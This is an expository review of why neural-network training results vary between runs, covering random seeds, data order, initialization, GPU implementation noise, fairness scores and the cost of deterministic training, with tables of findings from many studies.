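Other measures can vary widely between seeds even when accuracy hardly does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) studied certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no change below a given size would alter the network's answer. Across ten networks for recognising handwritten digits, the standard deviation was 0.057 points for accuracy but up to 28.9 points for certified robustness.

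Le and Cao then repeated Jordan's split-half test with two sets of 50 inputs. For the digits, the correlation between the halves was 0.97 to 0.99, so some networks really were more robust than others. For photographs of frost on Mars, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the size of the change. With only ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 is indistinguishable from zero, so the Mars result is much less conclusive. Le and Cao doubt that adding test data would remove the variation in certified robustness, and their digit results support that view.

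Image generators also differ between seeds by more than measurement noise. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained one generator with 25 seeds and scored it by FID, which compares statistics of generated and real images. Retraining changed the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same trained model. For a fine-tuned language model, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports variation between runs roughly twice the test-set sampling error.

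### Unfamiliar data

Jordan's theorems concern only new examples from the same population as the test set. Models that are equally good on that population may still differ on another one. Jordan scored the same 1,000 ImageNet networks on four other datasets. ImageNet-V2 imitates the way the original photographs were selected, while the other three differ from it by design.

| Test collection | Estimated distribution-wise standard deviation |
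|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch has a standard deviation of 0.257 points across runs, so the best and worst of 50 runs will differ by more than a point on average. Ordinary ImageNet scores are almost no help in predicting which runs will do better on ImageNet-Sketch. For most pairs of test sets, accuracy on one explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on the other. The exception was ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, at 14%, probably because both contain many drawings.

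Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found far larger differences in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets. A network could succeed by checking either whether a sequence had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or whether the brackets were properly nested. The training sequences satisfied both rules or neither, so both rules fit the data equally well. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar sequences.

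Li and colleagues then tested the networks on sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((", and counted an answer as correct if it followed the nesting rule. They compared networks that differed only in initialization or only in data order. Accuracy on the unfamiliar sequences often differed by at least 10 points, and the largest gap was over 90 points.

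A gap that large means that the networks had learned different rules. A network that always counts brackets scores 0% on this test, even though counting solves the task it was trained on. Of 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small), 18 used a cruder rule on unfamiliar sequences, judging them by the first bracket alone. They could not have used this rule on familiar sequences, because it gives the wrong answer for about half of the negative ones.

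Li and colleagues built the task to be ambiguous, and they expect random variation to matter less, but not disappear, in larger models. The 90-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary models vary. But it shows that models with nearly identical scores on familiar data can behave completely differently on other data. Jordan's results on ImageNet-Sketch show a milder form of the same problem with real images.

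### Choosing a model and comparing methods

Jordan's result implies that someone who wants one good model gains almost nothing by searching for a lucky seed when training is stable and the new data resemble the old. If a researcher trains ten of the 64-epoch networks and keeps the one with the best test score, that network will score about 0.23 points above average on the test set, but its expected advantage on new photographs is only about 0.01 points. The lucky seeds that Picard found would probably lose most of their advantage in the same way.

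Jordan suggests that if every run produces an equally good model, practitioners can safely train each configuration once. This is reasonable advice for obtaining a model, but not for comparing two methods by their test scores, because the score of a single run still has a standard deviation of 0.15 points, whatever the cause. If one method is truly better by 0.1 points, it will still score lower in nearly one in three comparisons based on a single run of each. Averaging several runs reduces this noise just as it would if the networks differed in quality.

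How much a larger test set would help depends on the cause of the variation. With four times as many test photographs, the standard deviation of the 64-epoch networks would fall from 0.15 to about 0.08 points. For the 4-epoch networks it would fall only from 0.56 to about 0.53 points, because most of their variation comes from differences between the networks themselves.

More runs on one test set cannot fully determine how two methods differ on the population, which Knopov and Shvai distinguish from how they differ on that test set. A test set may by chance contain many examples that suit one method. That advantage appears in every run, so adding seeds does not reduce it and the spread between runs does not reveal it. Even an unlimited number of Jordan's 64-epoch runs would leave an uncertainty of about 0.18 points in the network's average accuracy on the population. Much of this uncertainty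 cancels when the two methods being compared have difficulty with the same photographs, but some may remain.

Researchers can estimate the remainder by resampling the test examples, or avoid it by drawing a fresh test set for every run. Neither approach helps if the benchmark differs from the data people will use the model on. Knopov and Shvai point out that accounting for that difference requires several benchmarks or an explicit model of how benchmarks arise.

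## How much data order alone changes the result

Researchers isolate the effect of data order by fixing the initialization and augmentation and changing only the shuffle. In ordinary image training, this produces almost as much variation as changing every seed at once. Changing only the initialization does too, so the separate effects add up to far more than the variation from changing all the seeds together.

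### A grid of fine-tuning runs

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large with every combination of 25 initialization seeds and 25 order seeds, or 625 runs per task, on three small tasks: MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). For SST, a larger sentiment task, they used 15 of each, or 225 runs. Only the 2,048 weights in the final layer, out of the model's 340 million, started with random values.

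All runs in a row of this grid share an initialization, and all runs in a column share a data order. The table gives the average standard deviation within rows and within columns, and the standard deviation over the whole grid. The CoLA figures are in hundredths of a correlation that ranges from −1 to 1, and the others are in percentage points.

| Task | Only order varies | Only initialization varies | Both vary |
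|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| RTE | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| CoLA | 9.0 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| SST | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Changing only the data order produced at least 89% of the full standard deviation on every task. Dropout was on in every run, and Dodge and colleagues do not specify which seed controlled it, so some of this variation may come from dropout.

Failed runs cause much of the spread on the three small tasks. Some runs learned almost nothing and scored close to what a model would get by always giving the most common answer, which is 53% on RTE. If one run in five scored 53% and the rest scored 70%, the standard deviation would be 6.8 points, about what the RTE runs showed. These large figures reflect unstable training more than the ordinary effect of shuffling. SST, with 67,000 training examples, is a better guide to that effect. Its standard deviation was 0.28 points,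 or two or three of its 873 validation sentences.

Later work has made such failures less of a problem. Jordan writes that Mosbach and others suggested several remedies in 2020, including raising the learning rate gradually at the start and training for longer at a lower rate. Jordan's own BERT-large runs on MRPC varied less but still differed in real quality.

By changing only the seeds, Dodge and colleagues also reached a best RTE score of 77.3%, about 7 points above the 70.0% and 70.4% that earlier papers had reported for the same model. However, this was the best of 625 runs, and the validation set had only 277 examples, so the gain amounts to about 19 examples. If 625 equally good models each had a 70% chance of getting any example right, independently of the others, their scores would have a standard deviation of 2.75 points, and the best would be about 8.5 points above average.

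Luck on the validation set could account for much of the 7 points, and only fresh test data could show how much. Real examples differ in difficulty, which would make the gain from luck smaller, and avoiding failed runs does help.

### Why the effects do not add up

The variance over a complete grid of initializations and orders has three parts:

total variance = I + O + J

I is the variance between initializations after averaging over orders, and O is the variance between orders after averaging over initializations. J is the interaction between them, which arises because an order that works well with one initialization may work badly with another. Varying only the order gives a variance of O + J, and varying only the initialization gives I + J. Both include J, so if J makes up most of the total, varying either one alone produces most of the variation.

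Squaring the MRPC figures in the table shows that I accounts for about 10% of the variance, O for 6% and J for 84%. (J includes any implementation noise, because each combination ran only once.) Changing only the data order therefore changes the MRPC score almost as much as changing all the seeds, but hardly any of this comes from some orders being better than others in general. On SST, O accounts for about a quarter of the variance and I for almost none.

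Dodge and colleagues tested whether some orders are better than others. On all four tasks, the order with the best average score was significantly better than the one with the worst. But they picked these extremes after seeing the results, and 25 orders form 300 pairs, so one pair could easily look significant by chance. Dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of pairs leaves only the SST result (p = 0.000013) significant. Dodge and colleagues suggest that order may matter more on SST because it has more data to arrange and more training steps in which the weights can move away from their initial values.

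When training amplifies small differences, the interaction between sources of randomness affects the result more than each source does separately. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen varied one source of randomness at a time in a 14-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs. Each row of the table covers 100 runs.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | Photographs on which two networks disagreed |
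|---|---|---|
| Data order | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Initialization | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| GPU routines without deterministic mode | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 points | 10.7% |
| One initial weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 points | 10.6% |

If the effects of the four sources were independent and additive, their combined standard deviation would be 0.47 points rather than 0.26. The standard deviations are uncertain by 0.01 to 0.02 points, so the slightly higher figure for data order is not good evidence that data order matters more than the other sources.

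The last row shows that a tiny change is enough to produce this variation. Summers and Dinneen give the example of changing a single weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. They compared a network altered in this way with an otherwise identical one. The accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, the two were different networks, though both were about 90% accurate (90.12% for the altered one).

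The difference grows because a slightly different weight leads to a slightly different adjustment, and over thousands of steps the two networks move far apart. Reshuffling the data changes every batch, which is a much larger disturbance than changing one binary digit. But once two networks differ as much as unrelated ones, a second source of randomness cannot separate them much further.

Linear models do not amplify differences in this way. When Summers and Dinneen changed one initial weight of a linear model by the smallest possible amount, none of its test predictions changed. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back, with a standard deviation of 0.14 or 0.28 points depending on the type of layer. They found the same pattern in several other image networks and a small language model. On MNIST, a much easier task of recognising handwritten digits, the tiny change produced only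 about half as much disagreement as changing all the seeds.

Differences that begin after training is under way can still change the result. Summers and Dinneen also trained networks identically, with the same initialization and data order, for a number of epochs before letting one source of randomness vary. When the variation began after 50 of the 500 epochs, the final spread in accuracy was nearly as large as when it began at the start. The spread shrank only gradually as they delayed the variation further.

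### How training length changes the picture

Jordan repeated the experiment for initialization, order and augmentation at several training lengths, using 4,000 runs for each distribution.

After one epoch, varying all three seeds gave a standard deviation of 1.33 points, and varying any one seed alone gave 25 to 40% less variance. After four epochs, varying only the initialization gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 for all three. After 64 epochs, the figures were 0.158 and 0.160 points, a difference too small to distinguish from zero even with 4,000 runs. Varying only the data order also gave about as much variance as varying all three. The gap closed gradually, and from about 32 epochs varying one seed gave as much variance as varying all three.

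Even in the one-epoch runs, the effects of the three sources were far from additive. If the sources had been equally important and their effects additive, each alone would have produced about 67% less variance than all three together. The interaction between them was therefore already large after about 100 weight updates, and it dominated with longer training.

Jordan also multiplied a single weight by 1.001 and counted how often the resulting network disagreed with the original. After short training, the two disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of photographs, compared with about 8.5% for networks with entirely different seeds. After 128 epochs, the disagreement rates were 5.14% and 5.19%. Changing only the first batch of data had a similar effect. Reusing the same shuffle for every batch but one would therefore remove almost none of the variation in a long training run.

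Since fixing one source of randomness doesn't help, Summers and Dinneen instead saved five versions of a network during a single run and averaged their predictions. This reduced the standard deviation of accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.26 to 0.19 points. Also averaging over altered copies of the test photographs reduced it to about 0.15 points. On ImageNet, where they had only 20 runs, the same methods did not clearly reduce the spread.

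### Whether initialization or order matters more

Other researchers disagree about whether data order or initialization matters more. According to Jordan's review of earlier work, Fort and others found in 2019 that order had a smaller effect than initialization on disagreement between networks when the learning rate was below its best value. Bouthillier and colleagues found that order had the larger effect.

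Bhojanapalli and colleagues, in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, concluded that initialization affects results more than data order does. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 five times under each condition, using a CPU to remove implementation noise.

| What the five runs shared | Photographs on which two networks disagreed | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
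| Nothing | 7.96% | 0.12 points |
| Data order and augmentation | 7.87% | 0.15 points |
| Initialization | 5.74% | 0.11 points |

Sharing the initialization cut disagreement by more than a quarter, while sharing the data order barely changed it. The effect on accuracy is much less clear. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.15 points could reflect the same true value. Networks can also be equally accurate while misclassifying different photographs, so a source of randomness that affects disagreement doesn't necessarily affect the spread of accuracy.

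The choice of measure may explain part of the dispute, since Bouthillier and colleagues focused on benchmark scores. But it can't explain the whole dispute, because Summers and Dinneen also measured disagreement and found the same amount from every source.

Differences in learning rate and training length could plausibly explain the rest. A low learning rate or a short run keeps a network closer to its initial weights, so networks that start from the same point stay more alike. This explanation fits Fort's result and Jordan's finding that nearly identical starting weights reduce disagreement after short training but not after long training. It does not account for Bouthillier and colleagues' finding that order matters more.

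The number of randomly initialized weights seems to matter less than one might expect. In the grid of BERT runs, random initialization affected only 0.0006% of the weights but produced about as much variation as data order.

Recent evidence from language models also suggests that changing either the data order or the initialization alone is enough to produce substantially different networks. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Averaging the predictions of three models with 300 million weights each gave a lower error than they projected for a single model of unlimited size. Averaging identical models would not reduce the error, so the improvement depends on the models making different mistakes. Varying only the order, or only the initialization, gave most of the benefit of varying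 both.

Summers and Dinneen had found the same on CIFAR-10. Averaging two networks raised accuracy by 1.81 points when only the data order differed, and by 1.82 points when only the initialization differed or when everything did. These gains measure how different the models' predictions are, so they are only indirect evidence of how much a single model's accuracy varies.

### Data order and fairness between groups

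Data order clearly matters more than initialization for one kind of measurement, fairness between groups. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They measured fairness by average odds, which is the gap between men and women averaged over two rates: the share of high earners correctly identified and the share of low earners wrongly labeled as high earners.

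Researchers trained 50 networks varying both the initialization and the data order, 50 varying only the initialization, and 50 varying only the order. Average odds varied about as much when only the order changed as when both did, but much less when only the initialization changed. The overall F1 score was fairly stable in all three groups.

The same contrast appeared during training. Ganesh and colleagues recorded average odds after each epoch and measured how strongly its ups and downs correlated between runs. The average correlation was 0.94 for runs with the same order but different initializations, and 0.04 for runs with the same initialization but different orders. Two other datasets gave similar results. In the three-part formula, O is large here because a given order has much the same effect whatever the initial weights.

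The most recent batches have the strongest influence. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved networks from different runs and epochs and trained them all on the same sequence of batches. The networks' fairness scores converged within 200 batches, less than a fifth of an epoch. High-earning women were the smallest group in the training data, and predictions for them changed almost twice as often as for any other group. A few batches with unusually many or few high-earning women can therefore shift a fairness score while barely changing the overall score.

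Ganesh and colleagues then used this effect deliberately, rearranging one epoch so that its final batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women, without adding or removing any examples. Training an existing network for that one epoch improved average odds about as much as established methods for reducing bias. An order with three low-earning women for every high-earning one made the gap worse. Someone could therefore make a model less fair by changing only the data order, and inspecting the dataset's examples would not reveal it.

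These results look very different from those on CIFAR-10, where no source stood out. Network size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Summers and Dinneen found instability in networks with a single hidden layer. The learning rate may matter more. Jordan, like Summers and Dinneen, reduced it to almost zero by the end of training, so the last batches could hardly move the weights. Ganesh and colleagues report a single learning rate for all 300 epochs, and at a constant rate the last batches would influence the weights as much as any others. If this is the reason, lowering the learning rate towards the end should make fairness scores depend less on the final shuffle.

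Because fairness depends heavily on recent batches, Ganesh and colleagues propose measuring its variation across the epochs of one run instead of training many networks. The spread over 200 epochs of one run closely matched the spread over 200 separate runs. This saves a great deal of computing, but it relies on the network continuing to change after its accuracy has levelled off, so it would not work for a training schedule that ends with a learning rate near zero.

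### Seeds that change more or less than the order

A seed labelled "data order" may also change the training examples themselves. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released language models in five sizes, with ten training runs of each. Its program shuffles documents, joins them, and cuts the result into sequences of about 2,000 tokens. A new seed therefore produces sequences that did not exist in any other run, in a new order, which is why the paper calls this a change in "batch composition".

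The collection includes versions of the 160-million-weight model in which only the data seed or only the weight seed changes. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used three runs of each kind to estimate how far each training example moved the weights towards their final values. By this measure, literary texts were more useful early in training, and scientific and technical texts were more useful later. This pattern was broadly the same across the models studied, so it does not seem to depend on one particular data order or initialization. The result is about which texts influence training, not how accurate the final model is, and three runs would be too few to compare the spread of scores.

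The opposite fault, in which changing the seed leaves the data order unchanged, is harder to notice. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, Liu and Wu (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images and reported averages and standard deviations over three seeds. Their seed controlled initialization and dropout but did not affect how the data was shuffled, so all three runs saw the 665,000 training examples in the same order. Liu and Wu disclosed this and described their standard deviations, 0.1 to 0.7 points on six accuracy benchmarks for their main method, as a lower bound on the full seed variance.

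They expect the correct figures to be only modestly larger. Jordan's 64-epoch results would support this, since one source alone was enough to produce all the variation. But Liu and Wu trained for one epoch and adjusted only 3% of the weights, so a closer comparison may be Jordan's one-epoch runs, where one source alone left 25 to 40% of the variance unaccounted for.

The averages are also less certain than they appear, because all three seeds used the same data order. On a test of whether models report objects that are not in the picture, Liu and Wu's main method scored 85.5% and an alternative version 85.0%, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 points. If this order favored the main method, all three seeds would share the advantage. More runs with the same order would make the average look more precise without removing that advantage.

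One line of code fixes this by resetting all the random number generators just before training begins. Researchers can check for the fault by printing the example IDs in the first batch under two different seeds. If the lists match, the seed probably isn't affecting the shuffle.

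## Differences that remain when every seed is fixed

Fixing every seed gives each run the same initial weights, data order and dropout. Two such runs on a GPU can still end with different accuracies because of implementation noise. In several standard image networks, this noise alone varies accuracy about as much as changing the seeds does, but in some smaller ones it has much less effect. Running the same code with the same seeds on another computer or with a newer library version can also change the accuracy.

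### How identical programs diverge

Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, describe three mechanisms.

Parallel data loading can change the data order. Libraries split the reading and preparation of examples among several processes to keep the GPU supplied. If the process preparing batch 7 runs slowly, batch 8 may reach the model first from another process, even though the shuffle was the same. Using a single process prevents this, as does a loader that holds batch 8 until batch 7 arrives.

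Some frameworks automatically select the fastest GPU routine for an operation, and their choice can change how a program rounds its sums. The framework times the candidates the first time the program needs the operation and keeps its choice for the rest of the run, so a chance fluctuation in speed that changes the choice affects every later step.

Rounding can also vary within a single routine because of atomic additions. When several threads add to the same memory location, the hardware performs the additions one at a time but in no fixed order.

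In language models, this problem occurs in attention, the part of the network that relates the words of a text to one another. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that some of the sums needed to adjust the weights combine contributions from many parts of the text. The GPU's processors compute these contributions in parallel, and each adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes.

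These differences start in the last digits, but training amplifies them, as it amplified the tiny change to one weight in Summers and Dinneen's experiment. Newer software has the problem too. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that framework documentation lists both automatic selection and atomic additions as sources of nondeterminism.

### Sixteen runs with the same seeds

Pham and colleagues trained six image networks with 11 combinations of library versions, all on the same type of GPU. They ran each network 16 times per combination with the seeds free to vary and 16 times with every seed fixed. The table gives the largest range they found for five of the networks, with the standard deviation in brackets.

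| Network | Dataset | Seeds free | Seeds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | MNIST | 10.8 points (2.6) | 0.1 points (under 0.1) |
| LeNet5 | MNIST | 90.4 points (38.7) | 1.2 points (0.3) |
| ResNet38 | CIFAR-10 | 1.9 points (0.5) | 2.7 points (0.6) |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 2.1 points (0.6) | 1.9 points (0.5) |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 2.8 points (0.8) | 2.9 points (0.7) |

Fixing the seeds made no detectable difference to the spread in accuracy of the three larger networks. It greatly reduced the spread for LeNet5, because four of the 16 runs without fixed seeds had failed to learn. Pham and colleagues attribute those failures to the initial weights. The fixed seed happened to be one that worked, and a different one might have made all 16 runs fail.

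The best-known result is for the WideResNet, whose accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2% across 16 runs with all seeds fixed. Sixteen runs span 3.5 standard deviations on average, so the 2.9-point range implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, close to the 0.7 that Pham and colleagues calculated directly.

Even this is probably a little high, because 2.9 points was the largest range among 66 groups of 16 runs. Across the 11 library combinations, the WideResNet's range was as small as 1.6 points and averaged about 2.1, which implies a standard deviation of 0.6. If every combination had that standard deviation, the largest of the 11 ranges would be about 2.8 points by chance, so there is no reason to think that the combination with the 2.9-point range was unusually unstable.

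The test set was also small, because Pham and colleagues used 7,500 of the standard 10,000 test photographs to choose which saved version of each network to keep, leaving 2,500 for testing. At 79% accuracy, independent errors on a test set of that size could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.8 percentage points. The WideResNet's variation is therefore compatible with Jordan's view that most differences between runs are due to chance on a particular test set.

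Pham and colleagues compared the 2.9 points with the 0.8 points by which a published method had beaten the same network. If two methods are equally good and each has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the new one will lead by at least 0.8 points in about one in five single-run comparisons. Testing on all 10,000 photographs could reduce this to about one in twenty, if most of the variation is luck on the test set. Pham and colleagues conclude that the published improvement may be real but the experiments do not establish it.

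They also give an example from their own runs with fixed seeds, in which ResNet56 averaged 91.2% and ResNet38 averaged 90.3%, a clear difference over 16 runs of each. But the best ResNet38 run scored 91.4%, higher than the worst ResNet56 run at 90.4%. Given the spread they report, a researcher who trained each network once would rank them wrongly about one time in nine.

Few practitioners expected variation of this kind. In February 2020, Pham and colleagues emailed 19,333 people who had contributed code to public deep learning projects and received 901 valid replies. With fixed seeds, 63.4% of respondents expected no variation between training runs, and 20.4% were unsure. Only 10.4% expected accuracy to differ by 2 points or more. About 5% of those emailed replied, so the exact percentages may not represent the whole field.

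Pham and colleagues also examined 225 deep learning papers from recent leading conferences and found that only 19.5% repeated identical training runs. Of these 225 papers, 33 used one of the networks they had tested and reported a gain smaller than 2.9 points, and 23 of the 33 did not report repeated runs. They conclude that variation between runs probably affects all 23 results. That conclusion is too sweeping, because 2.9 points is an extreme difference between runs. A gain of 2.5 points would be about two and a half times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

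### Separating seeds from tooling

In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured the two kinds of variation separately. In one set of runs, they varied the seeds with deterministic mode on. In another, they fixed the seeds with deterministic mode off, so that only implementation noise remained. In a third, they let both vary.

The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy in percentage points. The first three rows combine results from three types of GPU, with ten runs per condition on each. The ImageNet row comes from five runs per condition on one type of GPU.

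| Network and dataset | Both vary | Only seeds vary | Only implementation noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

For ResNet18, implementation noise alone produced about as much variation as changing the seeds. The effects of the two sources were not additive, and neither are those of initialization and data order. Five runs are too few to tell whether the lower ImageNet figure reflects a real difference.

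In the small network, implementation noise had less than half the effect of the seeds. This network was also far less stable overall, and it was the only one without batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training steadier. Adding it reduced the network's standard deviation from 0.86 to 0.30 points. Changing a network's design can therefore improve stability more than removing one source of randomness.

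Networks with similar accuracy can disagree on many individual predictions. On ImageNet, two networks trained with the same seeds disagreed on 14.68% of the photographs, compared with 14.89% for networks trained with different seeds in deterministic mode.

Scores for small groups also vary more. Zhuang and colleagues measured how often a network missed an attribute that was present in photographs of celebrities. With all seeds fixed, this rate had a standard deviation of 0.4 points overall but 1.6 points among men, who had the attribute in only 0.8% of the training photographs. We would expect some of this extra variation in any score that depends on few examples.

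ResNet18's accuracy did not vary at all with fixed seeds on a TPU, a Google chip that carries out its operations in a fixed order. With new seeds, it varied about as much on the TPU as on GPUs.

Even on the TPU, rounding affected the results when the data order changed. Zhuang and colleagues put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into a single batch, so that shuffling could change only the order of the additions. The trained networks would have been identical in exact arithmetic, but they gave different answers on some test images. Part of the measured effect of data order therefore comes from rounding, although with ordinary batches shuffling also changes which examples share a batch.

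### Noise, offsets and bugs

A new computer or library version can change a score through noise, a fixed offset or a bug. Noise changes the score for each seed but not the average over many seeds. A fixed offset shifts that average, for instance because a new version has different default settings. More runs in one environment will neither reveal nor remove the offset. A bug can look like noise or an offset, but its effect disappears when the bug is fixed.

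*Questionable Answers in Question Answering Research* (Crane, 2018) tested several such changes on one small network, which ranked candidate sentences so that those answering a question came first. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the range of scores on two collections of questions, TrecQA and WikiQA.

| What changed | Settings tried | Range on TrecQA | Range on WikiQA |
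|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch version | 5 | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| Maths library and brand of processor | 4 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| Number of processor threads | 6 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Conventional processor or GPU | 5 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Random seed | 200 | 0.039 | 0.071 |

Crane calls seeds by far the largest source of variation, but the ranges are not directly comparable because Crane tried 200 seeds and at most six settings of anything else. If the scores are normally distributed, 200 runs have an expected range of about 5.5 standard deviations, which implies standard deviations of 0.007 on TrecQA and 0.013 on WikiQA. Two random seeds would then differ by about 0.008 on TrecQA and 0.015 on WikiQA. Most of the other changes affected scores roughly as much as drawing a few new seeds would.

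Many published improvements were no larger than these differences. Crane lists 11 successive gains on WikiQA, with a median of 0.008. Nine of them were smaller than the typical difference between two of Crane's seeds, and five were smaller than the effect of changing the number of threads. Many of the gains were therefore too small to confirm with one run, but over the whole sequence the best published score rose from 0.619 to 0.743, far more than seeds could explain.

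In Crane's comparison of a CPU with a GPU, the choice of device acted as noise. The same 200 seeds gave the same average score on both, within the uncertainty, but their ranking changed considerably. The rank correlation between the devices was only 0.41 on TrecQA and 0.46 on WikiQA, so a seed that scored well on one device often had an ordinary score on the other.

The evidence on PyTorch versions is less clear. Four versions gave identical scores, and the fifth scored 0.026 lower on TrecQA. Scores from two random seeds would differ by that much only about 1% of the time, which hints that the fifth version scores lower whatever the seed. But Crane made many comparisons, used only one seed to compare versions, and found that the fifth version scored slightly higher on WikiQA. Repeating the comparison with several seeds would show whether the version changes the average score.

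By contrast, noise cannot explain the differences between some versions of the model's own code. Three versions scored about 0.67 on TrecQA instead of 0.75, and about 0.54 or 0.55 on WikiQA instead of 0.67. These gaps are nearly twice the full range over 200 seeds. Crane does not identify the cause, but the changes to the code must have substantially altered the model or its training.

The problem persists in current software. Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio (2026), in *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, trained networks to sort scientific papers by topic, using the citations between them. They ran the same code with the same ten seeds on an NVIDIA GPU with PyTorch 2.11 and on a laptop processor with PyTorch 2.14. The table gives results for two network designs, GCN and GIN, on two collections of papers.

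| Network and dataset | Average change for the same seed | Expected difference between two seeds | Correlation between machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 0.59 points | 1.30 points | 0.76 |
| GCN, CiteSeer | 0.89 points | 1.58 points | 0.76 |
| GIN, Cora | 1.63 points | 2.08 points | 0.44 |
| GIN, CiteSeer | 1.88 points | 2.78 points | 0.47 |

Changing the machine and PyTorch version moved a GCN's score about half as much as a new seed did, and a GIN's about three-quarters as much. One GIN run changed by 7.5 points. Implementation noise may not account for all of this. The random changes to the training data came from the random number generator of whichever device held the data, so the same seed could alter the data differently. Copetti and colleagues also did not check that the two PyTorch versions produced the same initial weights.

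One study trained each network with seven methods and found that averages over ten seeds changed by up to 0.94 points for GCNs and 1.73 for GINs. These changes are not clear evidence of a systematic offset. For GINs on CiteSeer, noise alone would give the change in a ten-seed average a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, and 1.73 was the largest of seven such changes. The ranking of the methods remained fairly stable, with correlations between 0.71 and 1.00.

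Copetti and colleagues also found that changing the number of processor threads on the same machine could change one run's score by up to 2.2 points. The networks' outputs were nearly identical, but a later step that used them to choose among a few fixed settings chose a different one. A tiny numerical difference that changes a choice between discrete options can have a large effect even without thousands of training steps to amplify it.

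Implementation noise is not always this important. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) lists several sources of variation that its seeds do not control, including atomic additions and parallel data loading. It reports that the drift they caused was smaller than the variation between seeds in every comparison inspected.

In *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023) modified three Keras example programs to run deterministically. They ran each program five times on 13 types of processor with four software packages, for 780 runs in total. The handwritten-digit classifier always scored above 99%. The accuracy of the other two, which judged film reviews and detected credit card fraud, ranged over more than 6 points, and a bug explains part of the variation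 in the experiment.

On GPUs, the film-review program's range exceeded 8 points with the packages from the TensorFlow team. Repeated runs in the same environment should have given identical results but did not. Coakley and colleagues traced this to a bug in NVIDIA's neural network library, and the program became deterministic when they rebuilt one of the packages with a newer version of the library. NVIDIA had fixed the bug in June 2021, but the TensorFlow team's package of July 2022 still contained it.

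The remaining variation is hard to interpret because Coakley and colleagues did not vary the seeds. Their 6-point range covers up to 52 environments, and changing the seed in a single environment might have produced a range just as wide. They recommend testing a claim in several environments. Using several seeds in each would also separate random variation between seeds from consistent differences between environments.

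### The cost of deterministic training

Deterministic mode restricts a program to routines that add numbers in a fixed order, which are often slower. Zhuang and colleagues found that ten common image networks needed 101% to 211% of their normal GPU time in this mode, depending on the network and the type of GPU. The worst case was a network with unusually large filters, which took about seven and a half times as long as normal on an older GPU and about twice as long or slightly more on two newer ones.

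The slowdown for language models is now more moderate. Qiang and colleagues report that deterministic mode reduces the speed of one step, the backward pass of attention, by up to 37.9%. Much of this slowdown comes from processors waiting their turn to add to a shared sum. Qiang and colleagues made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast by rearranging the work so that processors reach each sum at different times. Most other operations in large-scale training slow down little when made deterministic, so training as a whole slows less than attention alone.

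Some developers go further and make each result independent of which other examples share its batch. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% in matrix-multiplication speed for one set of routines that does this when running a trained model. The Chinese company DeepSeek built such routines for both training and running models, and its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal.

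DeepSeek's main reason for determinism is debugging. If the training error suddenly jumps, engineers can replay a deterministic run and look for the numerical cause. Determinism is much less useful for deciding whether one method is better than another, because a repeatable score can still be atypical. If the WideResNet run that scored 77.3% in Pham and colleagues' study had been deterministic, every rerun in the same environment would have reproduced that unusually low score.

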